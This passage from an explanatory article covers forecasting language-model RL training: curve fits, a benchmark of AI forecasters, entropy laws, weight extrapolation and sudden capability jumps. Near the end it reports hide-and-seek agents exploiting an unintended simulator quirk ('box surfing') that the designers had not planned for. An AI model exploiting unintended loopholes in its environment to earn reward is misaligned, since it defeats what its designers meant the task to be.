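The formula describes a score that only rises, so it cannot represent a run that gets worse. Khatri and colleagues saw several such runs. Their original baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek-AI's did so after about 6,000. In both cases, a smooth curve through the earlier scores would have predicted further improvement.

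The trouble usually came when answers were cut off at the length limit. In runs with the usual batch size, once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, performance typically fell and did not recover unless the team intervened. Cut-off answers also leave fewer useful examples in each batch. ScaleRL interrupts long reasoning and tells the model to give its final answer, and it kept the share of cut-off answers below 5% for more than 90% of training on the 8-billion-parameter model. With batches of 2,048, the share sometimes approached 7%, but enough complete answers remained to keep training stable. On Scout, it stayed below 2%. Forecasters should track this share alongside the pass rate because it can reveal problems that the fitted curve doesn't show.

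Several runs with GSPO, one of the newer losses that had raised the ceiling, failed in a different way, collapsing partway through training with less warning. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the problem for the 8-billion-parameter model, but repeated restarts did not fix it for Scout. The team looked for a software error and found none.

Entropy was a poor guide to final performance. It measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means that the model still samples varied continuations. Some researchers have proposed predicting performance from how quickly entropy falls. But the runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had almost identical entropy at each training step, even though the larger-batch run did much better on other benchmarks throughout.

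The close match between forecast and result is therefore evidence about stable recipes, and the team found ScaleRL by discarding unstable ones. A developer using an untested recipe cannot assume that its scores will follow a fitted curve as closely. With a stable recipe, the result held up across several changes. For example, when the team trained on mathematics and coding together and fitted a separate curve for each subject, the scores from extended training still followed the curves.

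### A line and a sigmoid on the same runs

Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws on their mathematics-only run and their mathematics-and-coding run. They used each law to forecast scores from the first 200 steps, then checked the forecasts against the actual scores up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. They fitted their curves to scores on public benchmarks, including some for skills that the training did not target, whereas Khatri and colleagues had used held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems.

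The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the line than to the sigmoid. The mathematics-and-coding run levelled off, and the sigmoid better predicted its average score and its results on the mathematics benchmarks and ACPBench, a test of planning. The line's predictions for that run were increasingly too high.

Suppose that both fits to the AIME 2024 exam scores ended at about 4,000 GPU-hours and the forecasts at 8,000. Using the fitted values, the line then predicts 38% for the mathematics-only run and the sigmoid predicts 35%. For the run that included coding, they predict 52% and 46%. At about 4,000 GPU-hours, the two laws were still within one percentage point of each other on both runs. They had also fitted the earlier scores about equally well, with an R² of 0.98 to 0.99, so those scores offered little help in choosing between them.

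The coding and planning forecasts, which were less dependable, also started from looser fits, with R² between 0.85 and 0.93, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for mathematics. For the mathematics-only run on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the fitted sigmoid had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at more than a million GPU-hours, hundreds of times more compute than the run used. The fit therefore gave no evidence of leveling off, and its ceiling was meaningless.

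The fit for MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, looks more reasonable but has a similar flaw. In the mathematics-only run, the fitted ceiling is again 100%, the highest value the search allowed, and the midpoint is at 4,170 GPU-hours, near the end of the fitted range. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values describe the curve's shape over the measured range and do not establish a long-run limit.

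They also offer a theory of why both laws fit so well. In their model, a language model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. RL makes strategies that earn reward more likely. Progress is slow when good strategies are rare, because the model seldom tries them, and when they are common, because few failures remain to learn from. It is faster in between. They prove that over a limited stretch of such a run, both a sigmoid and a line against the logarithm of compute come close to the true curve, and that the possible error shrinks with the square of the stretch's width. They measure width by how much the probability of choosing a good strategy changes.

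The proof relies on strong simplifications, since it considers a single training problem and assumes that the model has already stopped improving at carrying out strategies. But its main implication agrees with the experiments. Either law should fit well over a short stretch, so a good fit there is no reason to trust that law further ahead. The theory doesn't show that either law is better in general, and it provides no way to predict a run's final ceiling from its early scores.

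### Choosing between the line and the sigmoid

The safest way to choose between a line and a sigmoid is to test both on scores the team already has. The team fits each curve to the checkpoints before the last doubling of compute, then compares its predictions with the held-back scores from that doubling. The team should use the sigmoid if it is more accurate by clearly more than the noise and if its ceiling moves by less than about 2 points when the held-back scores are added to the fit. Otherwise, the team should use the line and extend it over no more than another doubling.

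In the 100,000-hour run, this test would have rejected the line at the halfway mark. A line through the scores at 12,500 and 25,000 hours, taken from the fitted curve with a starting level of 30%, predicts 66.2% at 50,000 hours. This is 4 points too high, an error many times larger than the noise.

A midpoint well inside the measured range is also reassuring, but it isn't enough on its own. For Cheng and colleagues' mathematics-only run, the AIME 2024 fit put the midpoint at 810 GPU-hours, far below the compute at which the fit ended, but the run's later scores followed the line more closely than the curve. The exam has only 30 problems, so a few unlucky scores in a row can look like the start of a plateau.

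If the forecast must reach further than a doubling and the ceiling is still uncertain, a single curve makes the forecast look more precise than it is. The forecaster should fit the sigmoid with a range of fixed ceilings, keep every curve that matches the scores to within their noise, and report the spread of final scores. For the invented runs above, a forecast made at 8,000 hours of the score at 100,000 hours would have to cover at least 59% to 71%.

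## Forecasting with more than the curve

Early scores can be equally consistent with a plateau at 60% or 75%, so a forecaster may need other evidence to choose between them. That evidence can come from the run's settings, including its learning rate, model size and planned length, or from complete curves of earlier runs. A forecaster with access to the model can also use internal signals. Shen and colleagues used pretraining loss this way before RL began. Other internal signals change between checkpoints, such as the model's confidence in each token and how its weights are changing.

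### From fitted curves to whole training logs

Learning-curve extrapolation is older than reasoning models. In 2015, Tobias Domhan, Jost Tobias Springenberg and Frank Hutter fitted several families of formulas to the early part of a neural network's learning curve, so that a program searching for good settings could stop unpromising runs. In 2023, Steven Adriaensen and colleagues introduced LC-PFN, which replaces the fitting with a neural network trained on synthetic learning curves. The network takes the start of a real curve and returns a range of likely continuations.

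Both methods use only past scores, which can be misleading. Many runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from a very small value. Progress may be slow in this period, and the scores alone can't show whether a run is still warming up or has stopped improving, but someone who has read the settings can tell.

Tea Leaves, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from public training runs, measures how much such knowledge helps forecasters. It has 150 pretraining runs, 150 fine-tuning runs (further training on example answers) and 150 RL runs, mostly from large, well-documented projects. The other 232 are community runs by 184 authors who shared their models online. Forecasters see the first 20% of each curve, along with the run's settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the training code. The team compared 11 language models with 8 other methods, including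 LC-PFN.

### One forecast worked through

One of the pretraining runs trained a tiny single-layer language model for 1,058 steps. Over the first 20% of the run, the loss fell from 11.21 to 6.79. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, received this part of the curve along with the run's settings, description and code. The table shows its forecast for the second half of the run.

| Share of the run | Actual loss | Middle forecast | 80% range | Last-value forecast |
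|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.70 | 5.70 | 5.28–6.12 | 6.79 |
| 60% | 5.50 | 5.54 | 5.10–5.98 | 6.79 |
| 70% | 5.42 | 5.40 | 4.95–5.85 | 6.79 |
| 80% | 5.28 | 5.26 | 4.80–5.75 | 6.79 |
| 90% | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.65–5.62 | 6.79 |
| 100% | 5.14 | 4.98 | 4.48–5.50 | 6.79 |

Over all eight points from 30% to 100%, the middle forecast missed by 0.045 on average and the last-value forecast by 1.24. The skill score is 1 − 0.045/1.24, or 0.96. When Claude Opus 5 was given only the curve, its average error was 0.58, for a skill score of 0.53.

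The extra information cut the error on this run to about a thirteenth of what it was, but the run is unusual. Across all the pretraining runs, the same information raised Claude Opus 5's skill by only 0.01, and on fine-tuning runs it lowered the skill by 0.19.

Average skill scores also need care, because Zhao and colleagues average the error ratios geometrically. Suppose a forecaster has a quarter of the last-value forecast's error on one run and one and a half times its error on another. The geometric average of 0.25 and 1.5 is 0.61, for a skill of 0.39. But if the last-value forecast missed by the same amount on both runs, the forecaster removed only 12.5% of the total error. Geometric averaging keeps runs with large numbers from dominating the average, but it can also understate a few bad misses.

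### Losses, rewards and sparse logs

The table compares LC-PFN, the best curve fitter in the main comparison, with two of the strongest language models.

| Forecaster | Pretraining loss | Fine-tuning loss | RL runs | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

On pretraining loss, the gap between Claude Opus 5 and LC-PFN is small enough to be due to chance. These curves are smooth, and their early shape provides most of the information needed to predict the final loss. On RL runs, which mostly log a reward, Claude Opus 5 is clearly more accurate. Its typical error was 57% of the last-value forecast's, compared with 87% for LC-PFN.

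These RL figures leave out the 17 of 150 runs whose logged score never moved from its last observed value. The last-value forecast was exactly right for those runs, so the skill formula would divide by zero. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it means the published skill describes only runs whose score changed later, and a forecaster at the 20% mark doesn't know which runs those will be.

Strong models did not always forecast RL runs well. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but had a skill of −0.15 on RL, because it kept predicting improvement that did not come. In about half of its RL forecasts, some predicted values fell outside the run's full range. Predicting improvement helped only on a group of 30 runs whose rewards did keep rising, where the other forecasts were too low.

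Data from later in an RL run helped the curve fitter, LC-PFN, more than the language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 90 RL forecasts, LC-PFN's error fell from 83% of the last-value forecast's error at the 20% mark to 59% at the halfway mark, while GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 68% to 69%. By then LC-PFN, which takes less compute to run, was the more accurate of the two.

Every method lost most of its skill on the community runs. The drop was worst for RL, where GPT-5.6 Sol and two other language models were about as accurate as the last-value forecast. Sparse logging appears to be the main reason. The typical community log had 7 measurements in each 2% of the run, compared with 59 in the curated sets. Even the best smooth curve, chosen in hindsight, fit the community runs less closely than the curated ones. Zhao and colleagues reproduced 95% of that difference by thinning the curated logs to match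 the community logs and adding similar noise.

### What settings and earlier runs add

Adding a description of the experiment raised Claude Opus 5's skill on RL runs from 0.33 to 0.43, but GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost nothing. On pretraining runs where warm-up took up at least half of the visible curve, the description cut Claude Opus 5's error by about a third, which is what we would expect if the model corrected for the slow start.

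The models may have used the text mainly to identify the kind of run. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each run's settings and description with those of another run from the same source on 100 test questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy barely changed. If the model had been working out the effect of each run's learning rate or size, the wrong settings should have lowered its accuracy.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that models can anticipate the effect of a specific change. The team trained 72 small language models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network at step 150. The freeze came after the first 20% of training, so the visible curves didn't show it. When told about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs where only one run had the change. Choosing the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right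 in 46% of pairs.

That perfect score is less impressive because a rule that rejected every run with the described change also got all 36 right. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of the loss increase is more convincing. It predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

Earlier runs helped more consistently than descriptions. For each of 123 pretraining and fine-tuning runs, the team searched a database of 1,726 past runs for the three with the most similar settings and gave their complete curves to GPT-5.6 Sol, which reduced its error by 39%. The search excluded runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that differ only in a few chosen settings). With a database of 17 runs, the reduction was only 10%, which could be chance. Adding random runs had almost no effect, so the benefit came from finding a close match.

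Forecasters that aren't language models can also use this information. FT-PFN, a relative of LC-PFN that can take related curves as input, reached a skill of 0.82 when given the same three neighbours, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, adding related runs more than doubled the error in 11% to 16% of cases. The experiment covered only loss curves, so it is unclear whether earlier RL runs would help as much.

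Some evidence suggests that training on past RL runs helps a model forecast new ones. Zhao and colleagues trained small open models to forecast from past runs, and found that adding thousands of runs, mostly from pretraining, made the RL forecasts worse. A later version, whose training data included 1,349 RL runs, reached a skill of 0.22 on a separate set of RL runs, where LC-PFN scored −0.09. A developer with a large archive of its own RL runs might do better.

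Better forecasts did not always lead to better decisions about which runs to continue. On ten pretraining sweeps, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first gave a final result that was, on average, within 1% of the sweep's range from the best. Keeping the current leaders instead took more runs to get that close, so the forecasts saved 34% to 43% of the training budget by comparison. On fine-tuning and RL sweeps, using the forecasts worked no better than keeping the leaders, because the runs that were ahead 20% of the way through were usually still ahead at the end.

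### Warnings before a run fails

Zhao and colleagues matched 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones to test whether failures can be detected in advance. The failures included collapsing rewards, jumps in loss from which the run never recovered, and sudden, large drifts from the model's starting behaviour. Each forecaster estimated the probability of failure from a short stretch of the log.

The team scored these estimates by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failing run than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When the data shown to the forecasters stopped short of the failure by 2% of the run's planned length, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.73. At 10%, they scored 0.61 and 0.67, respectively. LC-PFN did no better than guessing at either distance.

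A practical monitor also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. The team set theirs to allow one false alarm for every five healthy runs. Excluding a monitor that used the same measurement that had defined many of the failures, the best method was a conventional statistical model trained on features of the curve. It caught 41% of the failures, and the best language model caught 36%. The language models cited the run's settings more often in false alarms than in correct early ones, which relied more on the shape of the curve and the size of the weight updates.

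At these rates, if a laboratory had 100 runs and 10 were going to fail, the best monitor would catch about 4 of the failures and raise about 18 false alarms. Stopping a run at every alarm would be a poor policy. In the test, the monitor saved an average of 20% of the budget per failing run but cut off 17% per healthy run. Failures would have to make up nearly half of all runs before it stopped more wasted training than useful training. It is more useful to have an engineer look at the run when an alarm goes off.

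All of these results come from public runs and logged training metrics, and forecasting may be easier or harder for companies' largest RL runs. A frontier developer has dense private logs, many internal measurements and an archive of its own runs, which should help, but its largest run may have no close match in that archive. The benchmark's targets are training losses and rewards, so even a high skill score is not evidence that anyone can forecast a dangerous ability or a held-out test score.

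### A ceiling predicted from entropy

Entropy, the measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is among the cheapest internal signals to record. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that it was closely related to the score in RL runs that took no special steps to control it. Their law is

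R = −a × exp(H) + b

where R is the score on held-out problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to the run. The quantity exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens among which the model is choosing. It is 2 when the model is evenly split between two tokens and 1 when it is certain.

The law implies a ceiling because entropy cannot fall below zero. At H = 0, exp(H) is 1 and the score is b − a. Suppose a run scores 30% when its entropy is 0.6 and 42% when its entropy is 0.2. These two measurements give a = 20 points and b = 66.4 points, so the ceiling is 46.4%. Most of the model's entropy is already gone, and its score can rise only about 4 more points.

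RL tends to reduce entropy because it reinforces answers that the model already favours. In a simplified setting, the change in entropy over one training step is approximately

change in H ≈ −η × Cov(log π, A)

where η is the learning rate, π is the probability of an answer and A is its advantage, meaning how much better its reward was than average. If likely answers also tend to earn above-average rewards, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Rewarding a rare answer has the opposite effect. In an RL run on a 7-billion-parameter model, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout, and entropy kept falling.

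The study tested 11 models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding. For the Qwen2.5 models, it fitted the law to the first 36 training steps, about 15% of the run, and predicted the scores over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. For the final score alone, the error was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding.

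Those errors are small, but there was little improvement left to predict. On average, the 11 runs made 76% of their total gain in the first twelfth of training. A run that gained 20 points overall would have had fewer than 5 left to gain at the 15% mark, and one that gained 8 would have had fewer than 2. In the second case, a coding forecast with an error of 1.9 points would be no better than predicting no change. Cui and colleagues did not report that comparison.

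The law also has no term for time. It converts entropy into a score, so predicting the score at step 236 requires knowing or separately forecasting the entropy at that step. Assuming that entropy eventually reaches zero gives a maximum score, but not when the run will reach it. A close fit is also easier to get than it may seem, because entropy and score both change quickly at first and then level off. When entropy is low, exp(H) is close to 1 + H, so the law is nearly a straight-line relationship between the two.

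The ceiling holds only if the team doesn't intervene to change entropy. Cui and colleagues also developed KL-Cov, a method that restrains the update on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for an RL software library, KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score over seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2%, but a 7-billion-parameter model gained only 2 points. Once entropy in the ordinary run had levelled off, entropy in the KL-Cov run was more than ten times as high. If a and b had stayed the same, higher entropy would have meant a lower score, so KL-Cov must have changed the relationship between entropy and score.

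Ordinary training settings may also change the curve. Cui and colleagues found nearly the same curve with three different RL algorithms and concluded that a and b depend on the model and the data. But the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that faster entropy collapse generally led to worse test scores, whereas with a fixed curve, a run that lost entropy faster would reach the same ceiling sooner. Making more weight updates from each batch of answers sped up the collapse and usually hurt performance.

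Low entropy can also be a good sign. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that models can improve whether entropy rises or falls. A strong model working on easy problems can benefit from concentrating on answers that are mostly right, while a weaker model on hard problems may settle on wrong ones. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, some low-entropy runs were improving, while another run kept its entropy but its accuracy zigzagged. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with almost identical entropy can perform very differently, which is another reason to doubt entropy as a predictor.

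Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other models and training data have shown different entropy patterns. The law is most useful as a warning in a plain RL run. If entropy is nearly gone and the score has flattened, more of the same training will probably add little. For any other recipe, a forecaster would have to show that the law fits before relying on the ceiling it predicts.

### Extrapolating the weights themselves

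*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the finished model's weights instead of its score. A forecaster can then run the predicted model and test it on any task.

The weights of a language model are stored in many large matrices. For each one, the team subtracted the values before RL from the values after it, leaving a matrix of changes, ΔW. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns,

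ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern combines two lists of numbers, u and v, with a strength σ, and the patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but a single pattern needs only about 8,000 numbers.

Cai and colleagues kept the strongest pattern in each matrix, scaled it up to match the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. On average, the resulting model had 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests. This worked much worse for models trained to imitate example answers, whose weights changed far more and in many more directions.

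The strongest pattern, u₁, also moved in a nearly straight line during training. The team collected u₁ from successive checkpoints and fitted a linear relationship between it and the model's accuracy, with an average R² of 0.91. A good fit is easy to find here, because each u₁ contains thousands of numbers and a run has far fewer checkpoints. The test on later checkpoints is stronger evidence, because predictions made from early checkpoints had an average error below 5%.

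AlphaRL, the method built on these findings, trains for a short period, measures how the strongest pattern in each matrix is changing, and extrapolates that change to a chosen target. It made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the final reasoning performance. A 2.5-fold speedup means stopping after 40% of the run and extrapolating one and a half times the distance already travelled. Stopping after 10% would mean extrapolating nine times the distance travelled by then, and a small error in the direction would grow in proportion.

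The method's assumptions are also weakest at early checkpoints. Cai and colleagues found that the strongest pattern performed slightly worse than the full set of changes early in training and caught up later. They suggest that the updates are scattered at first and gradually settle into one direction. Some parts of the network, especially the attention layers (which combine information from different tokens), followed less regular paths throughout.

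The fair baseline for the 96% figure is the accuracy of the checkpoint from which the extrapolation starts. The figure is a share of final accuracy, which includes what the model could already do before RL. Suppose RL raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, so that 96% of the final accuracy is 57.6%. In Cui and colleagues' runs, models had made more than 93% of their gain after a third of training. At that rate, the unmodified checkpoint would already score at least 58.6%, and extrapolating its weights would have made the model worse. These were different runs, so AlphaRL may still have helped in its own experiments.

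A straight line through the weights also assumes that training continues in the same way. Like a line through the scores, it would have missed the jump in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's performance when the developers doubled the maximum answer length.

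## Runs that rise suddenly

Every forecast so far has relied on early scores that contain some information about later ones, but some RL runs provide almost none. Their scores stay near zero for hundreds of steps, then quickly climb to a level that no curve fitted to the flat part would predict. Other runs improve steadily and then jump because the developers changed a setting. Forecasters can ask about planned changes, but when the training setup stays the same, they have to predict a rise from the run itself.

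### Waiting for the first success

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a model can learn only from batches that contain a success. The pass@k formula gives the probability that a batch of n attempts contains at least one, if each attempt succeeds with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a batch of 768 attempts (16 at each of 48 problems) has a 1 − 0.9999^768, or 7.4%, chance of containing at least one success. The first success therefore takes about 13.5 training steps on average. The wait grows quickly as successes become rarer.

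| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in a batch of 768 | Average steps to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.96% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 54% | 1.9 |
| 0.01% | 7.4% | 13.5 |
| 0.001% | 0.76% | 131 |
| 0.0001% | 0.08% | 1,300 |

A single success strongly affects its own group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With one success in 16 answers, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one gets −0.26. The other 47 groups, in which every answer failed, contribute nothing.

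*What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the model never succeeded and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps, because the task was far too hard for it. According to the same account, a flat start is normal and doesn't prove failure. With batches of 768, a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has a 30% chance of going 156 steps without a success.

### How success feeds on itself

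Successes also make further successes more likely. In evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation describes strategies that spread in proportion to how common they already are and how far they do better than average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that some standard learning rules follow this equation when their steps are very small, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation, with added random terms, for RL with verifiable rewards. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is p, so correct answers beat the average by 1 − p. The equation becomes

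dp/dt = k × p × (1 − p)

where k sets the speed of learning. Suppose p starts at 0.01% and k is 0.02 per step. The success rate reaches 1% at step 231, 50% at step 461 and 99% at step 690. It rises 2,500 times faster at the midpoint than at the start, although nothing about the training has changed.

Under this equation, success starts slowly but doesn't rise very abruptly, since going from 1% to 99% takes twice as long as going from 0.01% to 1%. GRPO can make the rise more abrupt relative to the slow start. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the size of GRPO's update on a problem scales with √(p(1 − p)), which is small when successes are rare. In a toy model with a single adjustable number, the log-odds of success, dp/dt is then proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5, and going from 0.01% to 1% takes 4.6 times as long as going from 1% to 99%. That ratio is only an illustration, because real networks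 have billions of adjustable numbers and the software that updates them often rescales the steps.

An average over many problems can hide sudden rises on individual ones. If each of 100 problems goes from 1% to 99% in 90 steps, and one problem reaches its midpoint every 10 steps, the average rises by a steady 10 points per 100 steps. If the midpoints are evenly spaced on a logarithmic compute axis instead, the average follows the log-linear law. A smooth benchmark curve is therefore no evidence that the model is improving smoothly at any particular problem. The average jumps only when many problems depend on the same missing skill.

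In real runs, models keep solving new problems and failing ones they solved before, which the average score hides. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of 1,024 problems and counted a problem as solved if any of its attempts succeeded. In one short stretch of training, 120 problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went the other way. Some of these changes are luck, because a problem with a constant 1% success rate has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so it can change status repeatedly without any learning.

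### A plateau of 450 steps

The clearest example of a sudden rise comes from DELTA-Code, a set of programming problems that *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced to test whether RL can teach a model something it could not do before. Some of the problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory has to accept every robot whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

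The model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, began with a pass@128 of zero on this family. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 puzzles, with 768 attempts per step. The model made no progress when they rewarded only programs that passed every test. They then tried partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. That share rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

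Training succeeded when the team gave partial credit for about 100 steps and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For roughly another 450 steps, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%. It then rose sharply, and the finished model solved essentially the whole family. At the reported speed of about three days per 1,000 steps on 16 GPUs, the plateau took around 520 GPU-hours. A developer who stopped runs that looked stuck would have ended this one before it improved.

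Sun and colleagues call the rise "grokking". The word originally described models that memorised their training examples and much later began to solve new ones. In this case, though, even the score on the training problems was flat.

The pattern also appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family and on a task that involves writing programs to simulate bouncing balls. In the bouncing-ball run, the original model could already solve a few of the easiest problems, so the team used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. The training score stayed near zero until around step 200, then jumped to about 70%. The model's score also rose from almost nothing to 60% to 70% on certain combinations of skills it had never practised together. A jump in the training score can therefore bring jumps on tasks that nobody was training or tracking.

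Partial credit does not guarantee a later rise. On a harder Manufactoria family called PREPEND, the partial score rose modestly and levelled off, and no program passed every test. Practice on related problems also gave mixed results. The team first trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Practice on the family that also involves matching patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, while practice on the family that treats the tape as a binary number left the model stuck at a low score. Nobody could have predicted from the difficulty of the practice problems alone which run would rise suddenly.

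### Gaps in difficulty

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, give a mathematical account of when plateaus occur. They study a very simple transformer, the type of network used in language models, on problems that require a series of operations in the right order. The network can already perform each operation and has to learn to pick the right one at every step. It gets a reward only if the final result is correct, and it trains on a mix of short and long problems.

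How training proceeds depends on R, the ratio between each problem length in the mixture and the next shorter one. When R is large, the network masters one length and then makes almost no visible progress on the next for a long time. The length of this plateau grows roughly as d^(C − 1), where d is the number of possible results and C is a constant that depends on the pretrained network. The rise from a 1% to a 99% success rate then takes time that grows only in proportion to the length of the problem. A moderate R lowers the upper bound on the plateau's length by a factor of about d^(C²/(C + R)), because partial skill at one length helps with the next.

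During a long plateau, training on the short problems keeps sharpening the network's choice of operations, even though its score on them is already near 100%. This eventually enables the network to solve the longer problems. Until then, its score on those stays near the bottom, and a forecaster would see two flat curves with no sign that the network was changing.

Huang and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained a model on multiplication. When the training mixture had many levels of difficulty, the model progressed steadily from shorter numbers to longer ones. When the gaps between levels were large, it failed at the longer numbers for long periods, and then its score either jumped or stayed flat. The theory covers a far simpler network than any commercial model, and it cannot predict how long a plateau will last in a real run. But it is a reason to check the training problems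 for gaps in difficulty before treating a flat score as permanent.

### A jump with a known cause

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's jump had a different cause. It came at step 8,200, 79% of the way through the run, when the developers doubled the maximum answer length. In the Nature version of the study, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues attribute the sharp rise in accuracy and answer length to this change.

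The size of the effect is uncertain because there is no reported second run that kept the old limit. Some of the effect may have required no learning. For example, if 10% of answers were hitting the limit and half of those would have been correct when finished, doubling the limit could immediately add up to 5 points. The model could then gain more over later steps by learning to use the extra space.

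A team can easily measure the immediate part in advance by testing its current checkpoint under both the old and new limits, then add the difference to the forecast. The later part is harder, but a forecaster can at least make separate predictions for the run with and without the change. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a language model predicted most of a planned code change's effect on the final loss, which suggests that such conditional forecasts can work.

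Changes in scoring need the same care, because a forecast made under one scoring method can look badly wrong when compared with a result from another. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's final result was 77.9% when each answer was scored separately, but 86.7% when only the most common of 16 answers was scored.

The distinction between changed and unchanged training isn't always clear. In DELTA-Code, the switch from partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward was planned, so a forecaster could have known about it. But the score jumped about 450 steps after the switch, and a forecaster could not have worked out when the jump would come just from knowing when the switch would happen.

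### New strategies in hide-and-seek

Games can produce sudden changes without any change in settings, because each side's improvement gives the other a new problem to solve. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders earned a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. Neither team was directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

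The hiders first learned to run away. After about 25 million games, they began building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and within another 10 million the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before the seekers could move.

Baker and colleagues thought this was the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to move a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulator let players push themselves along while gripping the box beneath them, which the designers had not planned for. The hiders responded by locking every box before building. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* says the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

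The wait for box surfing made up about 70% of the training up to that point. Someone forecasting at 76 million games, a fifth of the way to box surfing, would have seen running and shelters but neither use of the ramps. The reward would not have reliably predicted later strategies either. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time.

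Small trial runs could also have misled a forecaster. Halving the standard batch size barely changed the number of games needed to reach the ramp defence, but runs with a quarter or an eighth of the standard size never reached it. Someone who had tried only those two sizes might have concluded that the players would never learn the defence.

### Early signs that have worked

The most useful sign that a run will rise suddenly is a rare success. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the bouncing-ball model improved quickly after a few early successes, while the HAS model stagnated without them. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using the task of finding a path through a network of points. When the original model never produced a correct answer, methods that added intermediate rewards or encouraged varied attempts all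 failed. Adding easier problems to the training set, without changing the algorithm, eventually let the model solve the hard ones.

Counting rare successes can also help a forecaster predict when a sudden rise will come. Suppose a run makes 76,800 attempts in each block of 100 steps, with 8 successes in the first block and 80 in the second. The success rate has grown tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, though both rates look like zero on an ordinary graph. If that growth continues, the rate will be about 1% in the next block and approach 10% in the one after. The random error in a count of 8 is about 3, so the true growth could easily be sevenfold or fifteenfold. Sun and colleagues did not test this kind of forecast, and growth need not stay constant, but the count requires no extra attempts because the run generates them anyway.

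Pass@k offers a similar sign before RL begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, and suggests using it as a low-compute check on whether RL will help. A pass@k of zero is harder to interpret. If a model fails all 128 attempts at each of 100 problems, its average success rate could still be as high as 0.023%. At that rate, about one in six batches of 768 attempts would contain a success. The HAS model went from a pass@128 of zero to near-perfect scores once it had the right help.

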